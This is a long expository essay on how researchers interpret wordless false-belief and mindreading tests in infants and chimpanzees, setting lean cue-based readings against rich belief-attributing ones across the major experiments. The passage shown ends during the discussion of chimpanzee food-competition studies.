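# Rich and lean interpretations of mindreading in infants, apes and language models

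## Wordless mindreading tests and two ways of reading them

In psychology, mindreading means attributing mental states such as seeing, wanting, knowing or believing to another agent, usually to predict or explain the agent's behavior. Many authors call this ability theory of mind. Adults do it routinely and can talk about it. A man who is asked why his wife is searching the coat cupboard may answer that she thinks her keys are there. Infants and apes cannot give such answers, so for more than forty years researchers have tested them without words, by recording what they choose or where and how long they look.

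Success on such a test can be explained in more than one way. A chimpanzee that acts as though it knows what a rival can see may be representing what the rival sees, or it may be responding to a visible cue, such as the direction of the rival's head, that happens to lead to the same behavior. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about which explanation fits the evidence, and the disagreement has recently extended to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which answer questions about a character's beliefs.

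### The chimpanzee question

The research goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They used the word "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had taken part in laboratory tests for a decade, four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. In one tape the bananas hung overhead, and in another a box full of cement blocks stood in the way. The trainer froze each tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution (such as the man stepping onto a box), and left the room so that he could not cue her. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

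Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they also considered other explanations. They ruled out that she had simply matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, because the same objects appeared in every scene. Association was harder to rule out, because Sarah had climbed and reached for things all her life and might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. They conceded that the first experiment could not distinguish between this explanation and their own.

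In further tests, Sarah picked a key for a man in a locked cage and a burning paper wick for a man shivering beside a dead heater. When she had to choose between intact and useless versions of the same object, she made one error in eight choices. She chose the photograph of a good outcome all eight times when the film showed a favourite trainer, but only twice in eight when it showed a man she did not care for. Premack and Woodruff counted this against the idea that she was merely picking what she would do in the man's place. Still, a subject that knows what people do with keys, and which people it likes, could make all these choices without any notion of what the people in the films believe.

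The journal printed commentaries alongside the article, and some of them changed the field more than the experiments did. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) asked why Sarah could not have reached her predictions by "purely behavioural computations". He held that only a difference in complexity could justify crediting her with beliefs about beliefs. Reaching the predictions by reasoning about the man's mind would have to be much simpler than reaching them without it. He also proposed a better kind of experiment, which would change one particular fact without the man's knowledge rather than test whether Sarah thinks he knows how heaters work in general. For example, she could see someone turn the key while he is not looking, or take the box away while a screen blocks his view.

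Daniel Dennett, another philosopher among the commentators, explained why such a change matters. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate his reason with an example. Suppose that A knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees B looking for food. A may well expect B to go to the basket, but A can predict this from where the chocolate is, without any idea of B's mind. Predictions from B's belief and from the facts are the same as long as B's belief is true, and differ only when B is wrong. In a false-belief task, the agent's belief differs from reality, so a subject that goes by the belief gives a different answer from one that goes by the facts.

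This rules out passing the test by predicting from the true state of affairs. A subject could still pass without mindreading by predicting from what the agent did or faced earlier, and much of the later debate concerns that possibility. Bennett added that an animal's behavior shows what it thinks only on some assumption about what it wants, and that the same holds when the animal interprets another agent. A test of belief must therefore first make clear to the subject what the agent wants.

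### Maxi and the chocolate

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists at first answered the 1978 question with "no" and set it aside, while researchers who studied children took it up. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the commentators' proposal into a story. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and while he is away his mother moves it to another one. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to name the cupboard where Maxi left it, despite knowing that it has been moved.

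Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds forgot where the chocolate had first been in only about 20% of their errors. In a second version, from 1987, the experimenter shows the child a sweet packet that turns out to contain a pencil, then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think it contains.

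Later work has confirmed the pattern. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) cites a 2001 meta-analysis in which fewer than 20% of children answered correctly at two and a half, and about half did at three and a half. "About age four" is the usual shorthand for this gradual rise. Children who fail typically name the real location or the real contents rather than answering at random (Moll, Ni and Stekeler, 2022).

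Developmental psychologists class the Maxi story as an elicited-response task, which *Teleosemantics and the puzzles of early human social cognition* explains as one where the participant must give an explicit answer to an explicit question. The child has to follow a narrative, understand that "where will he look?" is about Maxi and not the chocolate, and keep its own knowledge out of the answer. A one-year-old or a chimpanzee would be unable to follow the narrative, so its failure would reveal nothing about whether it understands belief. The reason three-year-olds fail is also disputed. Some researchers think they lack the concept of belief, while others, Zimmer notes, think they have it but struggle with the task's processing demands. Settling that dispute, or testing apes at all, requires a measure that doesn't depend on asking a question.

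### Two ways to measure a look

The first of the two main methods is violation of expectation. Researchers measure how long a subject looks at an outcome, and they take longer looking as a sign that the outcome contradicted what the subject expected. Zimmer describes the best-known design, which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon introduced with infants in 2005. It has these steps.

1. In the familiarisation trials, an agent plays with a toy, hides it in one of two boxes, and after a pause reaches into that same box. The infant thereby gets some reason to treat the agent as wanting the toy.
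2. In the belief-induction trial, the toy changes place. In some conditions the agent watches; in others she does not, and so is left with a false belief.
3. In the test trial, the agent reaches into one of the boxes and stops there. The experimenter times how long the infant goes on looking.

If infants look longer when the agent reaches into one box than when she reaches into the other, the researchers conclude that the longer-watched reach went against the infants' expectations. This conclusion is indirect, because infants also look longer at things that are new, bright or moving. A difference in looking time is evidence about expectation only if the design controls for those other causes.

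Anticipatory looking, the second method, measures where the subject looks just before the agent acts. The subject watches a film while an eye tracker, a camera that records where on a screen the eyes are pointing, follows its gaze. The familiarisation scenes again show that the agent fetches an object from wherever she saw it go. In the false-belief scene, somebody hides the object, and while the agent is turned away or out of view, somebody moves it and then removes it from the scene. Because the object is gone, a look at one of the boxes cannot simply be a look at the object's true location. The agent then returns and is about to search, but has not yet chosen a place. Researchers take the subject's looks during this interval as its prediction. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, the interval lasted six seconds, during which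 a man reached towards the middle, between the two boxes.

Some studies count only the first look. Kano and colleagues recorded that too, but noted that recent work has relied mainly on the differential looking score, which uses all the looking in the interval. Call the time spent on the box where a mistaken agent would search T, for target, and the time spent on the other box D, for distractor. The score is

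(T − D) / (T + D).

The differential looking score runs from −1 (all looking on the distractor) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (all looking on the target). Another measure is the proportion of looking that went to the target, T / (T + D), which runs from 0 to 1, with an even split at 0.5. A subject that looks at the target for 3 seconds and at the distractor for 1 second has a differential looking score of (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 and a proportion of 3 / 4 = 0.75. The score is always twice the proportion minus one, so the two carry the same information, but 0.5 is a clear preference on the first scale and no preference on the second. Neither figure depends on total looking time, so 0.3 seconds on the target and 0.1 seconds on the distractor also give a score of 0.5. A subject that looks at neither box has no score.

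### Seeing, knowing, believing

A subject that looks to the right place might have attributed any of several mental states to the agent. The simplest is perception, which is whether the agent can see the object now. Knowledge goes further because it persists, so an agent who watched the hiding still knows about it after turning away, while one who did not watch is ignorant. Belief goes further still, because its content may be false, and an agent with a false belief will act on it in a specific way. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others intend, perceive and know, but none at that date that they understand false beliefs.

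In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between ignorance and false belief. A child who thinks Maxi believes the chocolate is in the first cupboard can predict that he will look there, but a child who thinks only that he doesn't know where it is cannot predict where he will look. The second child can still give the correct answer by assuming that people who don't know always get things wrong. With two cupboards, the wrong one is the empty one, where Maxi left the chocolate, so the child can pass without thinking about belief. One research team argues that four- and five-year-olds pass the verbal task this way, using a rule it calls perceptual access reasoning (reported in Medical Xpress, 2021). Its evidence is that when a third, empty location is added, children guess between the two empty ones. If the team is right, even the spoken answer at age four, which sceptics about infants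 use as their standard, is weaker evidence of belief attribution than it seems. The same worry arose early in research on infants. According to Zimmer, the researchers who designed an influential anticipatory-looking test of 2007 suspected that the 2005 looking-time result might reflect an attribution of ignorance, and wanted a stronger test of false belief.

### Rich and lean

The vocabulary for these disagreements comes from a broader argument about infant research. In April 1997 the Society for Research in Child Development staged a debate in Washington between the developmental psychologists Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke, and a journal published their papers the following year. Haith (1998), in *Who put the cog in infant cognition*, asked how much of the cognition that researchers reported was in the infant's head and how much was in the theoretician's mind. He thought the prevailing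 interpretation of infant behaviour was "much too rich". Spelke (1998), on the other side, stressed that researchers had overcome an old barrier to studying children who cannot yet speak by adapting tools for investigating human cognition.

A rich interpretation of a mindreading test result credits the subject with representing another's mental state. A lean interpretation attributes the same result only to cue-following, a learned rule, association, attention or memory. Lean interpretations have little in common except that none of them credits the subject with representing another's mental state.

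Infants watch a woman hide a toy in a red box on the left and, a little later, reach into the red box. While she is away, the toy moves to a blue box on the right. She then comes back and reaches into one of the boxes. Infants look for an average of 12 seconds when she reaches into the red box and 20 seconds when she reaches into the blue box, where the toy is.

On the belief reading, the infants registered that the woman saw the toy go into the red box and missed its move. They took her to think that it was still there, expected her to reach for red, and looked longer when she went to blue. (A cautious defender of the rich side might retreat to ignorance: the infants took her not to know, and expected her to get it wrong.)

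A behaviour-rule reading explains the infants' expectation without supposing that they attributed a thought to the woman. On this reading, they expected her to reach for red because they relied on a rule that people tend to search for objects where they last saw them. Zimmer traces this rule to a 2005 proposal by Perner and Ted Ruffman. The infants might have learned it by watching people look for things, or been born with it. Because "saw" is itself a mental word, a strictly lean version must replace it with something visible, such as where the woman's face was pointing when the toy went in.

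On a novelty reading, the infants looked longer because they saw a new combination of colour and movement, not because they expected anything of the woman. They had watched an arm move left to something red, and then saw one move right to something blue. Zimmer credits this kind of explanation to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes.

A control condition can help to choose between these readings. A second group of infants sees the same events, except that the woman stays and watches the toy move to the blue box. She now correctly believes that the toy is in the blue box, and she also last saw it there, so on both the belief reading and the rule reading the infants should look longer when she reaches for the red box. On the simplest novelty reading, the reach for the blue box is still the new one, so the infants should still look longer at that. If they look longer at the red reach instead, a defender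 of the novelty reading has to find some other difference between the two films, perhaps that the woman's presence during the move changed what the infants attended to and remembered. The rule reading already fits this result, because the place where the woman last saw the toy changes along with the place where she believes it to be. Some philosophers argue that for any control an experimenter can devise, some behaviour rule will fit the result as well as the belief reading does.

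## The case that infants attribute false beliefs

Defenders of the rich interpretation accept that a behaviour rule could explain the result of any single experiment. But they argue that children under three succeed on many kinds of false-belief task, and that belief attribution is a single explanation for all of these successes. Most of the early argument relied on four experiments published between 2005 and 2010.

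### Looking longer at 15 months

For *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested 56 infants whose average age was 15 months and 7 days. An actor hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box that stood beside a yellow one, and then reached into the green box on two further trials. Each infant saw one of four versions of the next trial.

In two versions, the actor ended up with a true belief about where the toy was. In one, she watched the empty yellow box slide towards the green box and back while the toy stayed in the green box. In the other, she watched the toy move to the yellow box. In the remaining two versions, her belief was false. In one, the toy moved to the yellow box while the doors were closed, so she should still have thought it was in the green box. In the other, she saw the toy move to the yellow box, then shut the doors and missed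 its return to the green box, so she should have thought it was in the yellow box.

The actor then reached into one of the boxes and paused. In all four versions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she had no reason to think the toy was. The F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was 31.24 for this pattern overall and 16.69 for the false-belief versions alone. Chance would produce values that large less than once in two thousand tries. But each infant saw a single reach, so every comparison was between groups of only seven, and Onishi and Baillargeon excluded another 14 infants for reasons such as fussiness, inattention and extreme looking times.

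The four versions together rule out several simple strategies. Infants who expected the actor to go wherever the toy really was would have shown the opposite pattern in both false-belief versions. Infants who expected her to keep reaching into the green box would have gone wrong whenever she believed the toy was in the yellow one. This second point also counts against the simplest novelty reading, because in those versions infants looked longer at the reach into the green box, which they had already seen on every familiarisation trial. (Heyes has proposed a more elaborate explanation of this kind.)

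The rule that people search where they last saw an object fits all four versions of the experiment. Onishi and Baillargeon pointed out that an infant using this rule would still have to track what the actor saw, separate that from what the infant saw, and predict the actor's behaviour only from what she saw. They preferred the belief reading for two further reasons. First, they assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour through mental states, an assumption sceptics don't share. Second, they had run newer experiments in which infants predicted an actor's search even when she had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues. Belief attribution explains both kinds of case, whereas a sceptic would need a separate rule for each.

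### Looking ahead at 25 months

In *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) wanted to rule out the possibility that infants in the 2005 study thought the actor was merely ignorant of where the object was. They measured anticipatory looking and removed the object from the scene, so neither box contained it. A child who thinks the actor is merely ignorant then has no reason to look at one box over the other.

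The children watched films in which a puppet bear put a ball in one of two boxes. An actor sat behind a panel with a window above each box. Both windows lit up and a chime sounded, and 1.75 seconds later she reached through one of the windows to get the ball. After two of these films, each child saw one of two versions of the test film.

1. The bear puts the ball in the left box, then moves it to the right box, and goes back to close the lid of the left one. The actor watches all of this. A phone rings, she turns round, and the bear takes the ball out of the right box and leaves with it. She should think that the ball is on the right.
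2. The bear puts the ball in the left box and the phone rings. While the actor is turned away, the bear moves the ball to the right box, takes it out again and leaves with it. She should think that the ball is on the left.

The two versions are built so that a child who follows a simple cue goes wrong in one of them.

| What the child goes by | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ball was first | Left | Left |
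| Where the ball was last | Right | Right |
| Where the actor last attended | Left | Left |
| Where the bear last acted | Right | Right |
| Where the actor last saw the ball | Right | Left |
| Where the actor believes the ball is | Right | Left |

Seventeen of the 20 children, whose average age was 25 months, looked first at the window that matched the actor's false belief (9 of 10 in the first version and 8 of 10 in the second). On average, they looked at that window for 956 milliseconds and at the other for 496. Ten adults who saw only the moments after the actor turned back could not tell which window she would open, so her posture probably did not reveal the answer.

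The last two rows of the table are identical, and Southgate and colleagues acknowledged that their data were "inevitably open to a rule-based explanation". They thought this explanation unlikely because it would need a great many rules to cover all of two-year-olds' apparent mindreading, such as deceiving people. Senju and colleagues later used blindfolds to try to distinguish between the explanations in those two rows.

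Another 16 children took part but were excluded, including 11 who had failed to look at the correct window in the second practice film. The result therefore comes from toddlers who had already learned what the lights and the chime meant. That selection may matter a good deal, since Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, found that only about half of the infants looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider a belief.

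### Seven-month-olds and a missing ball

Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010) argued in *The Social Sense* that infants keep track of beliefs even when nobody is about to act on them, which neither of the experiments above shows, and that they do so at a much younger age. They showed animated films to 56 seven-month-olds, 14 in each of four experiments.

The key comparison is between two films in which the infant sees a ball roll behind a screen and later leave the scene. In one, an agent watches the ball leave before he goes away. In the other, he goes away while the ball is behind the screen, so he should believe it is still there. The agent then comes back, and the screen drops to show no ball. The infants knew in both films that the ball had gone, yet they looked longer at the empty space when the agent should have expected a ball (F = 7.29, p = 0.01).

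In a further experiment, the screen stayed up at the end and the difference disappeared, so the earlier part of the film had not caused it. In another, a pile of boxes appeared at the end instead of the agent, and the difference remained. Kovács and colleagues concluded that infants compute an agent's belief automatically, hold it alongside their own, and keep it after the agent has left. *Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6 months of age* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) used the same films with an eye tracker and found a similar pattern at seven months but not at six.

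The study's adult evidence has held up less well than its infant evidence. Adults pressed a button faster on seeing the ball when only the agent had reason to expect it. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* reported the same effect across eight studies and traced it to the timing of an attention check. That explanation doesn't directly apply to infants, who had no button to press, but it means the adult result is no longer evidence that the process is automatic.

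It is also unclear what the infant result means, because a person who knows that someone else expects a ball need not be surprised to find none. Kovács and colleagues suggested that infants might be expecting the agent to be surprised. A 2025 pupil study, *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory by 18 Months*, points to another possibility. When an agent had a false belief about where an object was, nine-month-olds' pupils responded as though the infants misremembered its location in line with the agent's view. The 18-month-olds remembered correctly, although the difference in their pupil response lasted less than a second and disappeared when averaged over five seconds. If the agent's view overwrites young infants' own memory, they are sensitive to what the agent saw, but it is less clear that they treat it as the agent's belief.

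### Helping at 18 months

Looking is a passive response, and some sceptics have said that infants who look longer may only be noticing something unusual. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, therefore gave infants an active task. A man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. A second experimenter moves it to the other box and locks both, either while he watches or as a trick while he is out of the room. The man then tugs at the lid of the first box, fails to open it, and looks disappointed.

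If the man saw the toy move, he can't want the toy, so the helpful thing is to open the box he is tugging at. If he missed the move, he presumably thinks the toy is in that box, and the helpful thing is to fetch it from the other one. Most infants did the helpful thing. When the man had seen the move, 21 of 25 went to the box he was trying to open, and when he hadn't, 18 of 25 went to the box with the toy. The 16-month-olds did less well. Twenty of 25 went to the toy when the man had missed the move, but so did 11 of 25 when he had seen it, as one would expect if the toy itself attracted many of them.

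Buttelmann and colleagues argued that ignorance can't explain the 18-month-olds' choices. An infant who thinks only that the man doesn't know where the toy is has no particular reason to go and get it for him. The infant has to see his tugging as an attempt to get the toy, and that makes sense only if he believes that it is in the box. This is a good argument as far as it goes, but it relies on a fairly demanding chain of inference in a child who is just starting to help, and a large share of the children never got that far. Eighteen further 18-month-olds did not help at all, and another ten helped only with a parent's assistance. (Including those ten left the result much the same.)

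Buttelmann and colleagues were also more cautious than some later summaries of their work. They left open whether 18-month-olds understand false belief in the same way as five-year-olds who answer the classic question.

### Why three-year-olds still give the wrong answer

Anyone who claims that infants understand false beliefs has to explain why three-year-olds point to the wrong cupboard when asked the classic question. Scott and Baillargeon (2017), in *Early False-Belief Understanding*, distinguish two views. On the fundamental-change view, children acquire a real understanding of false belief in the preschool years, and the infant results reflect either a minimal version of it or something else. On the substantial-continuity view, which Scott and Baillargeon hold, infants and four-year-olds have the same understanding, and three-year-olds fail because the classic question is harder than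 the infant tasks.

The processing-load account develops the second view. Scott and Roby (2015), in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, hold that the capacity to represent beliefs emerges in infancy, but that whether a child can demonstrate it depends on the demands of the task. In every false-belief task, the child has to notice what the agent did and didn't see, infer her belief, and retrieve it when she returns. A direct question also requires the child to interpret the question, choose an answer and hold back its own knowledge. A three-year-old may manage each of these steps separately but fail to do them all at once.

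Accounts differ on which part causes the difficulty. Scott and Baillargeon treat inhibitory control as central, drawing on a model by Alan Leslie and his colleagues. The question "Where will Sally look for her marble?" strongly prompts the child to answer with the marble's real location. The child has to suppress that response to answer according to Sally's belief, and young children are bad at this.

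Evan Westra and the philosopher Peter Carruthers put more weight on how the child understands the question. Roby and Scott (2018), in *The relationship between parental mental-state language and 2.5-year-olds' performance*, cite them among several researchers for the idea that a child may take "Where will she look?" to mean where she ought to look, or where the toy is. If so, a three-year-old may know what Sally thinks and still give a different answer because it seems helpful. Helming, Strickland and Jacob (2014), in *Making sense of early false-belief understanding*, similarly propose that children are overwhelmed because they have to make sense of two actions at once, Sally's search and the experimenter's act of asking.

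The best evidence for the account comes from telling children the story without asking the direct question. In *False-belief understanding in 2.5-year-olds*, Scott, He and colleagues read toddlers a picture-book story about Emily, who hides an apple and naps while her friend moves it. The last page had two pictures, one of Emily searching where she had left the apple and one of her searching where it now was. The experimenter said only, "Emily is looking for her apple." The 14 toddlers who heard this story looked at the first picture for 3.6 seconds on average and at the second for 1.8. Another 14 toddlers heard a version in which Emily watched the move, and they showed the reverse preference by almost the same margin. So children well under three could follow a story with much the same language as the Maxi task and look longer at the picture that fitted a false belief.

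Scott and Roby made a task of this kind harder by giving three-year-olds a similar story in which key lines were ambiguous. As a group the children performed at chance, and those with weaker verbal skills tended to look at the picture that matched reality. There was no such link to verbal skill when the story was unambiguous. If three-year-olds lacked the concept of false belief, it would be hard to explain why a clearer story should help them. The result shows that processing load can hide an ability, but it doesn't show that this happens in the classic task.

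According to Southgate and colleagues, the sceptics Ruffman and Perner asked why the pull of reality, if it makes three-year-olds fail false-belief tests, does not also make 15-month-olds fail, even though they have less self-control. Southgate and colleagues reply that the word "where" triggers the pull, because children hear it as a question about the object before they consider the agent. Infants watching a silent film hear no such question.

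Having to suppress the object's real location doesn't fully explain toddlers' failures. Southgate and colleagues note that even when someone eats the object, leaving no current location to suppress, children succeed at three but not younger. In *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger (2017) cite such low-inhibition tasks against the processing-load account. Defenders can plausibly answer that the child must still interpret the question and choose a response. But each added source of difficulty makes it easier to fit any failure to the account, so its supporters need to specify in advance which changes to the task should help and at what age.

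Removing the direct question doesn't always help, either. In a 1994 experiment by Clements and Perner, the experimenter only wondered aloud where the character would look. Among children of 35 months and older, 88% looked at the object's original location, but 77% of the younger children looked at its current location. Scott, He and colleagues consider later findings of this type too mixed to settle whether toddlers fail or whether small procedural changes make the task too hard for them.

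### One hypothesis, many methods

By 2017 Scott and Baillargeon had counted more than 30 published reports of children under three succeeding on tasks that omit the direct question. Researchers had recorded pointing, facial tension and brain activity as well as looking, reaching and helping. Toddlers had also performed as expected in a Salar community in western China, a Shuar/Colono community in Ecuador and a Yasawan community in Fiji.

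The studies also tested different kinds of false belief. After critics asked for evidence from "a variety of belief-inducing situations", Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested whether 18-month-olds could attribute a false belief about what an object is, rather than where it is. Scott, Richman and Baillargeon (2015) showed 17-month-olds a thief who swapped a rattling toy for a silent one. The infants seemed to understand that the trick would work only if the two toys looked the same.

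One experiment is especially useful because it tests belief attribution against the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019) showed infants an agent who put a ball in a box and left. A second agent moved the ball to a cup and, when the first agent returned, told her, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants then looked longer if she reached for the box. The rule predicts the opposite, since she last saw the ball in the box. A sceptic can add a rule that people also go where they are told, but defenders of belief attribution object that the lean account needs a new addition after each experiment, while theirs predicts the result from what it already assumes. Scott and Baillargeon conclude that low-level explanations are increasingly unlikely to account for everything.

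The argument relies on many results together. Suppose that each of five successes has a 40% chance of being due to something other than belief attribution. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the five is due to belief attribution is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the same flaw would explain all five, the probability stays at 40%, however many experiments with that flaw researchers add.

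The argument therefore needs reliable results whose errors are independent. A tally of published successes can't establish reliability, because it leaves out failed attempts that never reached a journal. The defenders' case for independence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because one rule, that people search where they last saw a thing, fits both the 2005 and the 2007 experiments. Applied in reverse, the rule also fits the helping study, since a man who goes back to where he last saw a toy probably wants the toy. It doesn't so easily fit the films of Kovács and colleagues, in which nobody searches for anything, or the experiment of Jin and colleagues. Those two results support convergence most, and they deserve more weight than another variation on the two-box experiment.

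Many of the studies also share a method, violation of expectation, so a fault in the method would affect all of them. Paulus (2022) argued that researchers should stop using it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) give the fullest defence in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. They reject the idea that infants in these studies are just looking at what is new. In a 1985 experiment, for instance, infants of five and a half months grew used to a screen swinging through a half-circle. When a box was in its path, they looked longer at the familiar half-circle, which the screen completed as if the box weren't there, than at a new, shorter swing that stopped at the box.

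In another of their examples, infants looked longer when a tall rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in a window that it should have filled. They no longer did so when the experimenters had first shown them two such rabbits, one on each side of the screen. The strangeness of the picture can't account for this change, because the test events were the same both times. Margoni and colleagues think the infants had worked out that there were two rabbits.

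Margoni and colleagues write that researchers must routinely test whether familiarity, perceptual bias or memory explains longer looking, and that doing so often teaches them more about what infants expect. They acknowledge that researchers can agree that infants have an expectation but disagree about how rich it is, and they leave those disputes aside. If their defence succeeds, it supports the claim that 15-month-olds expected the actor to reach into a particular box, but it does not settle whether they expected this because of what she believed or because of where she had last seen the toy.

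## The case that apes attribute perception, knowledge and belief

The modern debate about apes starts from a failure reported in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996). Chimpanzees could beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. They chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. But when one person had a bucket over his head, they begged from either. An animal that understands seeing should avoid a person with a bucket over his head just as it avoids one whose back is turned. These chimpanzees seemed to know only that begging works when a person's front is toward them.

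A 1994 experiment by Povinelli's group gave a similar result. Two people, only one of whom had seen where food was hidden, pointed to different places, and the chimpanzees followed both equally. In their 1997 book *Primate Cognition*, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call reviewed the field and concluded that apes and monkeys use past experience to predict others' behavior but do not understand the goals, perceptions or beliefs behind it. By 2008 they had changed their minds about most of this, largely because of experiments in which chimpanzees competed with each other for food.

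### Who saw the food

Researchers designed the new experiments because they suspected that the old ones had put chimpanzees in an unfamiliar situation. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, point out that chimpanzees compete with their groupmates for any food that one animal can keep for itself, and that most of them probably never meet anyone who shows them where such food is. They may therefore not understand a human who offers food or points to it. Reports from the wild suggested that chimpanzees do better when competing. Jane Goodall described a chimpanzee that had spotted fruit in a tree and neither took it nor looked at it until the others had left.

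Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on either side of a third, with the doors raised just enough for each to look in and see the other looking. A person placed two pieces of food in the middle room. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which was on her side of a small barrier. The dominant took almost all the food it could see and reach, so the subordinate's best chance was the piece behind the barrier. Subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the other.

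A subordinate could choose the piece of food hidden from the dominant without any idea of what the dominant sees, by waiting to see where the dominant goes and then going elsewhere. The experimenters therefore gave the subordinate a small head start, so that she had to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials they also shut the dominant's door, so that she could not watch the dominant's behaviour. Subordinates still preferred the hidden piece, and they did not treat a transparent barrier as a hiding place.

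That experiment concerns what the dominant can see now. The 2001 study tested whether chimpanzees keep track of what a rival saw a short time ago. Having seen something is the simplest sense in which a rival can know about it. Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants.

1. Through the gap under her door, the subordinate watches a person put one piece of fruit on her side of one of two cloth bags. The dominant's door is either ajar, so that the dominant watches too, or closed.
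2. In half the trials the dominant watches this first hiding, and the person then moves the fruit to the other bag, with the dominant's door either still ajar or now closed.
3. The person shuts the dominant's door, whatever its position before, and opens the subordinate's. The dominant stays shut in until the subordinate's hand touches the floor of the middle cage or 30 seconds have passed.

When the subordinate chooses, it always faces two bags, with a piece of fruit behind one of them, and a closed door opposite. The conditions differ only in what happened earlier. Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant had missed the hiding than when it had watched, and more when it had missed the move than when it had watched the move. In both comparisons, all eight animals whose scores differed between the conditions differed in the predicted direction. Their scores did not change over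 the four sessions, so they were probably not learning a trick during the experiment. When the dominant knew where the fruit was, some subordinates sat in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, even though the way to the fruit was open.

The subordinates may have been frightened by the sight of a dominant staring in. Hare and colleagues reply that the dominant watched the first hiding in both of the conditions in which the fruit moved, so fear of a watching dominant should have been equal in the two. A subtler explanation is that a dominant's stare marks a particular place as the dominant's own. Hare and colleagues answer this with a control from the 2000 study, in which only the dominant could see the food, and subordinates let into the room went to either side at random. The control suggests that subordinates learn nothing from a stare about food they haven't seen, but it doesn't rule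 out that they remember a stare at food they have seen. That version of the explanation survived for several years.

The second experiment made it harder to argue that subordinates merely avoid food at which a dominant has stared. A dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and its door was then closed for 90 seconds before opening a little to show the subordinate her competitor. In half the trials this was the same animal. In the other half the experimenters had swapped it for a second dominant, which had been out of the area during the hiding and could not know where the fruit was. Eight subordinates had eight trials each. Seven got more fruit against the newcomer, including both animals that had not taken part in the first experiment, and the eighth did equally well against either dominant. Everything up to the swap was identical, so a subordinate that merely avoided food at which some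 dominant had stared would have done equally badly in both conditions. To do better against the newcomer, she had to remember which dominant had been looking.

A third experiment gave no such result. The subordinate had to choose between two pieces of fruit, only one of which the dominant had seen go into its final place, and she showed no reliable preference for the piece the dominant didn't know about. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a new tactic. Eight of the ten dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached first, which they did in 34% of trials, and what a dominant has seen hardly matters if it follows her. They also suggest that two pieces of food may be too much to keep track of. The first explanation is better than most explanations of a null result because it rests on behaviour they recorded, but they came up with it afterwards. The chimpanzees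 therefore used what a rival had seen to decide whether to go for food, but not to decide which food to go for.

They also interpreted the positive results cautiously. They suggested that chimpanzees may "rewind the tape", noticing what the rival sees during the hiding and later acting as if the rival were seeing it now. This requires some understanding of seeing and some memory of what the rival saw, but not the idea that another animal might be mistaken about the world.

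### Knowledge without false belief

Most of the food-competition results still fitted one lean rule, that a chimpanzee avoids any food a dominant has looked at in its present place. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) call this the "evil eye" hypothesis in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*. To test it, they turned the competition into a turn-taking game. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a table with three opaque cups, and a person put a piece of food in each of two cups. The subject saw both pieces go in, while the competitor saw only one. One chimpanzee then chose a cup out of the other's sight, and the other chose next.

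The order of choosing separates the two hypotheses. If the competitor goes first, he has probably taken the piece he saw, so the subject should pick the other. If the subject goes first, both pieces are still there and it makes no difference which she picks. Under the evil eye hypothesis, she should avoid the piece the competitor saw regardless of who goes first.

Ten chimpanzees played the game. Excluding trials on which they picked the empty cup, they took the piece unknown to the competitor 62 times out of 105 (59%) when they chose second and 57 times out of 115 (50%) when they chose first. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.007) because it appeared in nearly all the animals, and eight of the ten picked the unknown piece on their first trial as second chooser. But the difference is small, and six-year-old children in the same position took the unknown reward about three times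 out of four. Kaminski and colleagues accept that the effect is "not overwhelming" and attribute this to the demands of the game, in which the chimpanzees couldn't see the food when they chose and had to remember where it was.

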